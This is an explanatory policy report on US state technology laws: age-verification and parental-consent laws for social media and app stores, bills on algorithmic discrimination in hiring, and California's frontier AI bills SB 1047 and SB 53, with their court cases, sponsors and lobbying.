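IFS, EPPC, the Center for Renewing America and the lobbying arm of the Heritage Foundation opposed the rewrite in a letter to legislators, which the Deseret News published. They objected that the new bill left the child to decide whether to open an account, and warned that "age assurance" could mean face scans or tracking a user's behaviour. They called the belief that the new version would do better in court "wishful thinking".

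As they had predicted, Senate Bill 194 failed its first court test. In September 2024 a federal judge blocked it as a likely violation of the First Amendment, because of its default settings and its ban on features such as endless scrolling. The 2023 law might not have survived either, since the stricter Arkansas law had already lost in court. The companion law on private lawsuits took effect that October.

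### Speech, privacy and parents

The institutes base their legal case on contracts. Someone who opens a social media account agrees to terms of service, which the companies describe as binding. States already require a parent's consent before a child signs a liability waiver or gets a tattoo. In *Protecting Kids Online*, Candeub, Morell and Toscano (2023) argued that a state may also require parental consent for an online account, and that such a rule regulates contracts, not speech.

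Almost every website has terms of service. If those were enough to justify requiring a parent's permission, a state could also require it for reading a newspaper online. Candeub and colleagues also argue that social media harms children through its design, whatever the posts contain. That argument distinguishes Instagram from a newspaper, but it depends on the contested evidence about harm.

NetChoice argues that the laws restrict teenagers' access to lawful speech and make all users hand over personal information. Paul Taske, a NetChoice lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that parents can already limit what their children see and that the laws put "the government in the driver's seat". Libertarian institutes have made much the same case. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute and Shoshana Weissmann of R Street have stressed that a site cannot identify children without checking adults as well.

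The institutes reply that parental control is weaker than it looks, because a child can lie about their age or open a second account. On privacy, Candeub and colleagues point to cryptographic methods that can confirm a user's age in under a minute without revealing who the user is. Their model bill would allow these methods but not require them. It would also accept a driver's licence and require companies to destroy the documents after seven days, though users would have to trust companies to do so.

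Some opponents came from outside the industry. Jessica Christensen, who left a polygamous group at 15 and co-founded a support organisation, sued Utah with others over the 2023 laws. She argued that the laws would cut teenagers in abusive homes off from help. The institutes' model bill does not exempt these teenagers, and it lets a parent read their messages.

### How courts decide

The First Amendment allows some laws that affect speech. Courts first decide how strictly to review such a law, and that decision often determines the outcome.

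| Kind of law | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Singles out speech by subject or message | A compelling interest, pursued by the least restrictive means | The law fails |
| Restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its content | An important interest, without burdening much more speech than necessary | Varies |
| Does not restrict protected speech | A rational connection to a legitimate aim | The law stands |

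The contract theory is meant to put a law in the last row of the table, and the design argument is meant to put it in the middle row. Exemptions can push a law into the first row. If a statute covers a site for sharing holiday photos but exempts one for sharing professional portfolios, a judge may conclude that the law depends on what people say. The model bill therefore took its definition of social media from a Texas law that a federal appeals court had upheld. The Supreme Court set that appeals ruling aside in 2024.

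Minors have free-speech rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Candeub and colleagues quote Justice Clarence Thomas's view, from his dissent in that case, that freedom of speech never included a right to speak to children without going through their parents. A court that adopted this view would be departing from the majority.

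The older cases on age checks also favoured the companies. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) the Court sided against a federal age-check law for pornography, partly because filters seemed a less restrictive way to protect children. The institutes wanted states to challenge such precedents, arguing that the old factual findings were no longer true because of smartphones.

Supporters of age-check laws got much of what they wanted in June 2025. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld, by six votes to three, a Texas law that makes sites check users' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that a state may keep such material from minors and that checking ages is an ordinary way to do it, so the burden on adults is incidental. This reasoning does not carry over easily to social media,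 because most of what teenagers read there is lawful for them to read. But the ruling weakened the objection that any age check violates adults' rights.

### NetChoice's wins and losses

NetChoice had filed seven lawsuits against these laws by October 2024, and federal judges had paused age-based restrictions in six states. NetChoice usually sought a *preliminary injunction*, an order that stops a state from enforcing a law while the case continues. It mostly brought *facial* challenges, which contest a whole law rather than its use against one company.

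The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which also set aside the Texas appeals ruling, made facial challenges harder to win. A challenger now has to identify everything a law covers and show that its unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones.

Georgia's law requires platforms to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent for accounts held by under-16s. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Georgia, Florida and Alabama, rejected NetChoice's challenge to it on October 15, 2026. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. NetChoice had named nine affected members but had not provided a full list or described the other sites the law covered, so the judges could not make the comparison. They did not decide whether the law is constitutional. A company could still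 challenge the way Georgia applies it, or NetChoice could return with better evidence.

The court also rejected an argument based on Section 230, the federal law that protects sites from liability for what their users post, because Georgia's limit on targeted advertising concerns the platform's own conduct. That month the same court lifted an injunction against Florida's limits on children's accounts, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*.

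Ohio won in the Sixth Circuit in June 2026. Masnick and Gellis of Techdirt, a site that opposes these laws, complained that the majority opinion began with selected horror stories and ignored evidence that social media's effects are mixed. They had warned that *Paxton* would be applied beyond pornography. NetChoice is preparing to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

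The states have not won every ruling. In August an appeals court revived NetChoice's attempt to block Tennessee's social media law, which requires parental consent for users under 18, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026). A judge let Nebraska enforce a rule that platforms give parents tools to monitor their children's messages. NetChoice appealed in July, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Wants Court To Block Nebraska Minor-Monitoring Law* (2026).

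### The turn to app stores

The institutes had already begun a second approach. Morell and Toscano (2023), in *Making Smartphones and App Stores Safe for Kids*, advised states to require phones to verify a user's age and turn on family filters for minors. Parents would then deal with one check on the device instead of one for each app. Morell and Toscano argued that Apple and Google would never do this voluntarily, because the companies take up to 30 percent of app sales and the checks would help competitors such as Meta. They credited Melissa McKay, a mother who had campaigned on the subject, with inspiring many of the ideas.

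In late 2023 Meta was campaigning for similar laws, which would require parents' approval in app stores, and it paid for a survey in which 79 percent of parents said they wanted to approve their children's downloads, as Fortune (2023) reported. These laws would move the legal duty, and much of the cost, from Instagram to Apple and Google.

In February 2025 the Digital Childhood Alliance (2025) announced that more than 50 child advocacy groups had joined it to promote an App Store Accountability Act in every state. Dawn Hawkins of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which had endorsed Morell and Toscano's brief, spoke for the campaign. Utah passed the first such law that March, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months. Senator Mike Lee of Utah and Representative John James of Michigan introduced a federal version. *App Store Accountability Act Supporting Organizations*, published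 by the Office of Rep. John James, lists state groups such as the Alabama Policy Institute among the federal bill's backers. The Office of Sen. Mike Lee promotes the bill with a poll by the Alliance, in which 88 percent of parents wanted app stores to require their approval.

The Alliance wrote the model text behind these bills, according to the Pixel Envy blog post *Lobbying Firms Funded by Apple and Meta Are Duelling on Age Verification*. Bloomberg, citing three people familiar with the funding, reported in July 2025 that Meta helps fund the Alliance. A 2025 op-ed in the Deseret News attacked the Alliance for presenting itself as a voice for parents while taking Meta's money. *Working the Refs*, by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of the industry, found that influencers with ties to Meta had also promoted the bills.

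The reports concern the Alliance, not IFS or EPPC, and do not say how much Meta gave or whether it helped write the text. The institutes published their own reasons for the policy more than a year before the Alliance's launch. Meta's money is better evidence of why the bill spread so fast than of where the idea began. Meta also belongs to NetChoice, which has sued to stop states from putting similar duties on Instagram.

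### The Texas case

Texas's Senate Bill 2420 requires app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. Developers must say which of four age groups their apps suit. Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law in December 2025, comparing it to making a bookshop check every customer's age at the door and get a parent's permission before a teenager could enter.

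The comparison shows that the law's main weakness is its breadth. A social media law covers services that legislators believe are harmful, while an app-store law also covers newspapers, dictionaries and Bible apps. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to the law forcing TikTok's sale and upheld it under the middle test. Joel Thayer, a lawyer who had reviewed Morell and Toscano's brief, defended the federal version of the app-store law before a House subcommittee and argued that the decision had cleared a path for such laws (Thayer 2025). He misread it as exempting a law from First Amendment review if the law's main justification has nothing to do with content. The decision still helps Texas, but the state has to defend the law's breadth.

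In late May 2026 the Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce the law while it considered the appeal, and on July 6 the Supreme Court declined to intervene, without giving reasons. Cobler and Nguyen (2026) reported in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* that an expedited hearing would follow in early August. Neither order settles whether the law is constitutional.

### Which laws are in force

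A state that wins on appeal may still have to wait to enforce its law, because the losing side can ask the court to delay its ruling. The table therefore gives the latest known step for each law.

| Law | Main duty | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, app stores | Age checks; consent under 18 | Enforceable since late May 2026, appeal pending in July |
| Florida | No accounts under 14; consent at 14 and 15 | Injunction lifted, October 2026 |
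| Georgia | Age checks; consent under 16 | Challenge rejected, October 2026 |
| Ohio | Consent under 16 | State won on appeal, June 2026; Supreme Court petition planned |
| Tennessee | Consent under 18 | In force from January 2025; challenge revived, August 2026 |
| Nebraska | Tools for parents to monitor messages | Judge allowed enforcement; NetChoice appealed, July 2026 |
| Mississippi | Consent under 18 | Supreme Court left it in force, August 2025 |
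| Utah, default settings | Privacy defaults; no endless scrolling | Blocked, September 2024 |
| Utah, private lawsuits | Liability for harm to minors | In effect since October 2024 |
| Utah and Louisiana, app stores | Similar to Texas | Not yet in effect in July 2026 |

When the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional but that NetChoice had not shown it needed emergency relief. Laws can therefore operate for years before courts settle whether they are valid. Most of these states require a parent's consent for an account, as the 2022 brief proposed, though several set the age below 18. Utah dropped that requirement to make its law easier to defend in court, but a court blocked the revised version.

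Laws can also change companies' behaviour before they take effect. In 2024 Instagram began to require a parent's permission before users under 16 could loosen its safety settings. Utah officials attributed the change to their pressure, but Meta denied this. The Utah House of Representatives' *2026* (2026) credits the 2023 laws with helping to shape the terms of a later settlement with Meta.

### Children and chatbots

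The first state laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, omit the two central duties in the institutes' model, an age check and a parent's consent. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, adds rules for users whom the operator knows to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. Like the model, California's law lets injured users sue for a fixed minimum sum, but such provisions are common in consumer law, so this is weak evidence of borrowing.

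The institutes may have had more influence on bills introduced in 2026. IFS has campaigned for limits on children's use of chatbots and has opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. Pham and colleagues' text comparison can't measure that influence, because it stopped in April 2025 and did not include the institutes' model bill.

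## Colorado and the bills on algorithmic discrimination

Software that employers, lenders and insurers use to sort people can do so unfairly without anyone intending it. Colorado passed the first broad US law on the problem in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, a few weeks before it was due to take effect. By then legislators in many other states had introduced similar bills. Some of these bills drew on a software company's model text and others on a civil rights group's. A think tank ran the network in which legislators compared drafts.

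### A gap in hiring rates

*Algorithmic discrimination* occurs when an automated system treats people worse, or produces worse results for them, because of race, sex, age or another legally protected characteristic, without good justification. Suppose 600 white and 400 Black people apply for jobs at a company. A program scores their CVs and passes the highest scorers to a recruiter.

| Applicants | Number | Passed to the recruiter | Selection rate |
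|---|---|---|---|
| White | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| Black | 400 | 72 | 18% |

The program selects Black applicants at 60 percent of the rate for white applicants. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 80 percent as a sign that a hiring test may be discriminatory. If the rates had been equal, 48 more Black applicants would have reached the recruiter.

Even if the program has no data on anyone's race, it may have learned from the company's past hiring to mark applicants down for career breaks or certain colleges, which may be more common in one group. Lawyers call an unjustified gap of this kind *disparate impact*, as distinct from *disparate treatment*, which is deliberate discrimination. An employer can defend a gap by showing that the criterion is necessary for the job, as a nursing licence is for a nurse. But a rejected applicant rarely sees the score or the two rates, so supporters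 of these bills want companies to look for the gap themselves.

Researchers at Stanford studied how one hiring algorithm handled 4 million applications to 150 employers, LexisNexis reported. About 26 percent of applications from Black applicants and 15 percent of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the algorithm had an adverse impact on their group by the standards of federal employment law. The study does not show how common such gaps are in other products.

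The bills divide responsibility between the *developer*, the company that builds an automated system or substantially changes it, and the *deployer*, the company that uses it. In the example, the vendor of the CV program is the developer and the employer is the deployer. Their duties apply when the system plays a part in a *consequential decision*, one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to things like a job, a loan, housing, insurance or health care. A program that recommends films is not covered. The two model texts differ sharply on how large a part the system must play.

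### Two model texts

Workday, which sells human resources software to more than half of the Fortune 500, is itself a developer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the company, claiming that he had been turned down for more than 100 jobs he applied for through its software. Workday says the case has no merit. The company's draft bill was marked confidential, but The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* made it public in March 2024. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a civil rights group, had published its own model bill, the *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023), three months earlier.

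| | Workday | Lawyers' Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Those built, marketed or modified to be the "controlling factor" in a decision | Those that make a decision, rank or recommend options, or help a person decide |
| Who assesses them | The companies themselves | Independent auditors with no financial stake, before release and then every year, if harm is plausible |
| Who may sue | Not the people affected | The people affected, for $15,000 per violation or triple their losses, as well as state attorneys general |
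| Main exemptions | In effect, any tool that only informs a human decision | Testing for bias, widening a pool of applicants, private clubs |

In a policy paper, Workday (2023) defended the "controlling factor" test by arguing that a tool that replaces human judgement is riskier than one that informs it, because it can make more decisions, faster, with nobody to notice a mistake. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, told The Record that the test "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law." An employer could always say that a person had made the decision, and without an outside audit no one could check whether that was true.

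The hiring example supports Scherer. The recruiter chooses among the 252 people the program let through, so the employer could say that a human decides whom to hire. But the program alone has rejected the other 748. Workday's argument is better suited to a tool that suggests interview questions. The Lawyers' Committee's text, by contrast, is too broad. It has no exemption for small employers, so a firm with ten staff might have to hire an auditor before using software that merely ranks CVs.

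The two texts share some vocabulary because both draw on an earlier California bill. Assembly Bill 331, which the legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2023, covered only tools that were a controlling factor in a decision. Workday praised that limit in its policy paper. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Online Civil Rights Act Highlights and Summary of Key Provisions* (2023) lists the bill among the proposals it borrowed from.

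### Which bills resembled them

The Record matched Workday's draft to six bills introduced in January and February 2024, in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. Pham and colleagues compared bill texts from 2023 to early 2025 and found nine state bills close to Workday's draft and twelve bills close to the Lawyers' Committee's, five of them in Congress. The committee wrote its model with Congress in mind, since the model gives the main enforcement role to the Federal Trade Commission. The latest federal version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), keeps the model's headings for its opening sections on discrimination and audits.

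Three of the bills that resemble Workday's draft are from 2023, before the draft became public. Pham and colleagues warn that those bills may have influenced the draft, rather than the reverse. Workday praised Assembly Bill 331, which makes this plausible for at least part of the draft.

Workday took part in drafting California's next bill, Assembly Bill 2930. Its lobbyist, Chandler Morse, said in Bauer-Kahan's press release that the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development." Fortune (2024) reported that Workday endorsed the bill after legislators removed a clause that let citizens sue. After later amendments, Workday downgraded its position to "support if amended", according to Pluribus News. The bill died in August 2024.

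Legislators could also use the same wording in bills that placed more demands on employers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Automated Decision Tools Act* uses the "controlling factor" test and lets deployers assess their own tools. It exempts employers with fewer than 25 staff unless their tool affects more than 999 people a year. But it would also make deployers send each assessment to the state's human rights department, and from 2027 it would let people sue if they could prove a tool had harmed them. Workday says it did not lobby on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island. If so, the text may have reached those states through other legislators.

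Opponents use the name "Workday bill" more loosely. In a guide for its members, the Communications Workers of America, a union, counts such bills in at least 11 states, including Colorado and Virginia (CWA (2026)). Text matching found none in either state. The Colorado and Virginia bills shared the features the union dislikes, such as self-assessment and no right to sue, but their wording came from elsewhere.

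### The lawmakers' working group

Much of it came through a network of legislators. Tech Policy Press reported that in 2023 several of them asked the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, to run meetings on AI between lawmakers and outside experts. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, chaired the group. Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers* reported that it grew from about 60 members to more than 200, from at least 45 states, in little over a year. Its steering committee included the sponsors of the main bills in Colorado (Robert Rodriguez), Virginia (Michelle Maldonado) and Texas (Giovanni Capriglione).

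In a December 2024 open letter on the site of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the group's members said they planned to release draft model bills within weeks. They stressed that no member was bound to endorse another's draft. Maroney had already used a similar group to spread Connecticut's data privacy law to other states. The Record described that law as industry-friendly.

Labour and civil liberties groups accused companies of steering the effort. Maroney told The Record that he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him their model bill. A Workday executive also presented the company's approach to the group in March 2024. Clyde Shavers, a Washington State representative who worked with Workday and other technology companies on his bill, defended such contacts as a way to avoid conflicting rules. In January 2025 the group also invited the Electronic Privacy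 Information Center, a critic of the industry, to discuss the Connecticut and Texas bills. Its speaker asked for a right to sue and definitions without loopholes (EPIC (2025)).

Conservatives accused the Forum of almost the reverse. A UnHerd op-ed in January 2025 cited $1.7 million in grants from three federal agencies and portrayed the group as Democrats trying to pass one bill in Republican states. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, took up the charge in an April letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) published. He alleged that the Forum had helped develop the Colorado, Virginia and Texas bills, had rewritten a web page to hide its support for President Biden's AI policy, and had refused to name members outside its steering committee.

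Jules Polonetsky, the Forum's chief executive, had already replied to critics in an update to the Forum's announcement of the group. He wrote that the lawmakers set the agenda, the federal grants did not pay for the group, and more than 90 percent of the Forum's money came from the private sector (Future of Privacy Forum (2024)). This answers the claim that the federal government was in charge, but the private funding gives the unions more reason to suspect the companies' influence. Calling the Forum a neutral facilitator also understated its role, since it wrote in its 2024 report on state AI bills that it "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals" (Future of Privacy Forum). Nobody has produced evidence that it wrote any of the three bills.

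The Forum withdrew from the group in February 2025, after only a few weeks of public criticism, to protect its reputation for being non-partisan. Princeton University's technology policy centre then took over, according to AI CERTs, a training company. Legislators had relied on the Forum for staff work that few of their own offices could do.

### Colorado's 2024 law

Rodriguez's Senate Bill 24-205 closely followed Maroney's Senate Bill 2 in Connecticut. Connecticut's bill failed in 2024 after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto (RILA, *AI Employment Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States*, 2024), but Colorado's passed. CDT, which had criticised Workday's text, worked on the Colorado bill with its partners and called it an important first step (CDT). Colorado's main union federation opposed the bill because it relied on companies to report on themselves.

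The law covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one, a wider test than Workday's. Developers and deployers had to use *reasonable care* to protect people from known or foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system every year and tell people when a system was in use. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and employers with fewer than 50 staff were exempt from most of its duties, according to MultiState's *Employment & AI*.

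Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former technology entrepreneur, signed the bill on May 17, 2024, but wrote in a letter that he feared it would burden a valuable industry and wanted legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. He also objected that laws against discrimination usually target intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results. The objection is only partly right, because federal employment law has covered disparate impact since a Supreme Court decision in 1971. The bill's duties to assess systems and manage their risks were more novel.

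### Delay, lawsuit and replacement

Companies spent the next two years trying to change or repeal the law. Many warned that technology businesses would avoid Colorado, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Developers especially disliked the prospect of sharing liability for discrimination with the businesses that used their tools, Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback* reported. Free-market institutes, including R Street, argued that the law would start a patchwork of conflicting state rules. The institutes' influence is hard to judge because the governor had wanted changes since the day he signed the law.

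An attempt to soften the law failed in the spring of 2025. In August the legislature met in special session and tried again, but consumer advocates, companies that build AI and companies that use it could not agree on who should be liable. Legislators instead delayed the law's effective date to June 30, 2026.

President Trump then singled out the law in a December 2025 order that also created a federal task force to sue states over AI laws. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court, and on April 27, 2026, the court temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing it, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace 2026).

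Seventeen days later, Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 law. Rodriguez sponsored the new bill too, along with other Democratic leaders, and it had broad support from both parties (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*). The lawsuit can't be the main reason for the change, because negotiations had been going on since 2024. But it probably weakened the law's defenders, who might have been left with a statute the state could not enforce if they had refused a deal.

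The new law applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The table is based on summaries by several law firms, including Lowenstein Sandler and ArentFox Schiff (*Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

| Duty in the 2024 law | Under the 2026 law |
|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Dropped |
| Yearly impact assessments | Dropped |
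| Risk management programmes | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days | Dropped |
| Public inventory of a developer's systems | Dropped |
| Telling people that a system is in use | Kept |
| Rights for people the system affects | Kept, but only after an adverse decision |
| Documents from developers for deployers | Kept in a shorter form, with records held for three years |
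| Enforcement by the attorney general only | Kept, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation |

The remaining rights include a plain-language explanation, a chance to correct wrong data and a human review, according to the news aggregator Particle's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. In the hiring example, the old law would have required the employer to check its CV program for discrimination every year. Under the new law, a rejected applicant can learn that a program was involved and ask for a human review, but the employer no longer has to compare 18 percent with 30 percent. A human reviewer who sees one CV at a time is unlikely to notice the gap.

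According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply, and the new law divides liability under them between developers and deployers based on how the developer intended the tool to be used. Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the new law also voids contract terms that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to someone else. Developers therefore can't make customers pay for the developers' violations, a protection employers had wanted from vendors, but employers can't pass on the cost of their own violations either. The same firm noted new accommodations for hospitals, insurers, lenders and schools that other laws already regulate.

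The new law is closer to what the technology industry said it preferred. When the 2024 law was not yet in effect, David Edmonson of TechNet, a trade association, told Bloomberg Government that transparency rules can often be more workable than "more onerous mandates". Brianna Titone, a Democrat who co-sponsored the 2024 law, told the same reporters that she still hoped for legislation to make developers share liability for discrimination.

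Colorado replaced its 2024 law before any of the main duties took effect, so it showed that a state could pass such a law but not that it could keep or enforce one. The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

### Virginia's veto

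Maldonado's bill in Virginia, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, narrowly passed the legislature in February 2025. It was weaker than Colorado's law because it covered only systems whose output was the principal basis for a decision. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), an association of consumer groups, thought the bill was full of loopholes.

Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March anyway. He argued that a rigid framework could not keep up with the technology and would fall hardest on start-ups without legal departments. R Street's Adam Thierer, who had publicly pressed Polonetsky on the Forum's role in such bills, welcomed the veto as a sign of a "more positive, pro-innovation direction in the states" (R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*). The bill's drafters had narrowed it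 considerably to make it acceptable to business, which reduced consumer groups' enthusiasm but did not win over the governor.

### Texas's narrowed act

Capriglione, a Republican, filed the first version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) in December 2024. It resembled Colorado's law and added bans on some uses of AI, such as social scoring. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, he worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank in Austin.

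Other institutes on the right and in the centre attacked the bill. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Fortune (2025) that such broad measures, if the country needed them at all, should come from the federal government. Thierer criticised the bill at the industry-backed Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's webinar on the worst technology policies of 2024 (R Street Institute's *Think-tank leaders flag AI policies that could form ‘techlash’ revival in 2025*). *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI*, an article in the technology publication Pirate Wires, attacked this whole family of bills as a permanent diversity bureaucracy. That framing put a Republican sponsor in a difficult position in the first months of Trump's second term.

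On March 14, 2025, Capriglione introduced a much shorter bill, which became law that June and took effect in January 2026. It bans using AI with intent to discriminate, and a statistical disparate impact is not enough to prove a violation, as PYMNTS explained. In the hiring example, the gap between 18 and 30 percent would violate the Texas act only if the attorney general could show that someone intended it. Deliberate discrimination in hiring was already illegal, so the act adds little for job applicants. The act also stops Texas cities from making their own rules on AI systems, as the state had already done with ride-hailing.

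The sponsor rewrote the bill within weeks of the criticism from institutes and commentators, which suggests that the criticism helped to shrink it. However, technology companies were lobbying over the same months, and he has not said which objections persuaded him. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's part in the first draft shows that conservative institutes disagreed about regulating AI, as they had about children's use of social media.

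Other legislators also drew back in 2025. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) found in *The State of State AI*, a Future of Privacy Forum report, that they were moving from sweeping frameworks to narrower transparency rules. Illinois had taken a narrower route from the start. In 2024 it amended its civil rights statute to ban employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and to require them to tell workers when AI influences an employment decision. The amendment took effect in January 2026. It does not require impact assessments or risk programmes, and the state agency that already handled job discrimination complaints enforces it. But it still covers discriminatory results as well as intent, the feature of Colorado's law that Polis had objected to.

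## California's frontier AI bills: SB 1047 and SB 53

While Colorado's lawmakers were concerned with unfair decisions about individual applicants, California's took up a rarer but larger danger in 2024. They worried that the most capable general-purpose AI models might help someone build a biological weapon, or carry out a destructive cyberattack with no human directing them. The legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 after a public fight, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which kept the earlier bill's disclosure rules and dropped most of the others. SB 53 was the first state *frontier AI law*, meaning a law that regulates developers of the most capable general-purpose models and is aimed mainly at catastrophic risks.

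### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied only to "covered models", which were trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations on computing power that cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on computing power.

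SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Comparably grave harms also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not.

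Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol describing the tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, and cloud companies had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

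Only the attorney general could sue over these duties. The standard was reasonable care, the ordinary test for negligence, and a court could compare a developer's precautions with those of its rivals. If a violation harmed people or property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model with $400 million in training compute costs, the limits would have been $40 million and $120 million. The state could also seek damages and court orders.

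Employees could go to the attorney general or the labour commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. This protection also covered corporate officers and any contractors or unpaid advisers who worked on such risks.

The first draft instead relied on a "positive safety determination", which the law firm Foley explained at the time as a developer's reasonable belief that its model had no hazardous capability. Wiener amended the bill repeatedly, and made the biggest concessions on August 19 and 22, 2024, days before the final votes. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), a commentary for the foreign-policy think tank Carnegie Endowment, describes most of them.

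| Subject | Before August | After August |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new state division for frontier models | The attorney general, plus a nine-member board that would approve updated thresholds |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" that a model was safe | "Reasonable care" |
| False statements to the state | Criminal penalties for perjury | No criminal penalties |
| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
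| Fine-tuned models | No minimum cost | Duties pass to the fine-tuner only above $10 million |

Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, had asked for some of these changes and then gave the bill measured support. Some advocates of regulation thought the concessions had weakened it.

### The bill's sponsors

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its "author", and an outside organisation that proposes or formally backs it is a "sponsor". Official bill analyses name the sponsors. Those of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research non-profit; Encode Justice, a youth organisation now called Encode; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group. Voters and legislators could therefore see who was behind the text, which was often impossible with the copied bills that reporters traced in 2019.

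The fullest account of what the sponsors did comes from Astral Codex Ten, a blog that favoured the bill and relied on anonymous supporters. Wiener had been attending informal gatherings on AI in San Francisco, and the blog credits the sponsors with much of the bill's detail. It assumes, without direct evidence, that Dan Hendrycks and his Center for AI Safety supplied the technical expertise. Economic Security Project Action came up with CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that academics could use, and the groups put what they wanted into one bill. Encode recruited more than a hundred members of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, to support it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also endorsed it, as did Elon Musk.

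### The opponents, and the money

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that national security risks were a matter for the federal government. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, ran the most confrontational campaign. Technology trade associations and the Chamber of Progress, a centre-left industry group funded by technology companies, also lobbied against the bill. R Street's Adam Thierer argued against it, as he later did against the Virginia and Texas bills. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill hypothetical, and Nancy Pelosi also opposed it.

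Opponents often said that big AI companies had designed the bill to keep out competitors. Three of the biggest opposed it, which is good evidence against that claim. Supporters may still have acted out of self-interest, since Anthropic and Musk's company xAI backed the bill and would have been bound by it.

People on both sides had financial interests that their readers might not have known about. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote the campaign's most influential op-ed, in Fortune, and the members of Congress and Pelosi cited it. The op-ed did not mention that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz. Critics of Hendrycks pointed out that he held shares in an AI company that stood to benefit from safety rules. He gave up the shares, which Astral Codex Ten estimated were worth about $20 million.

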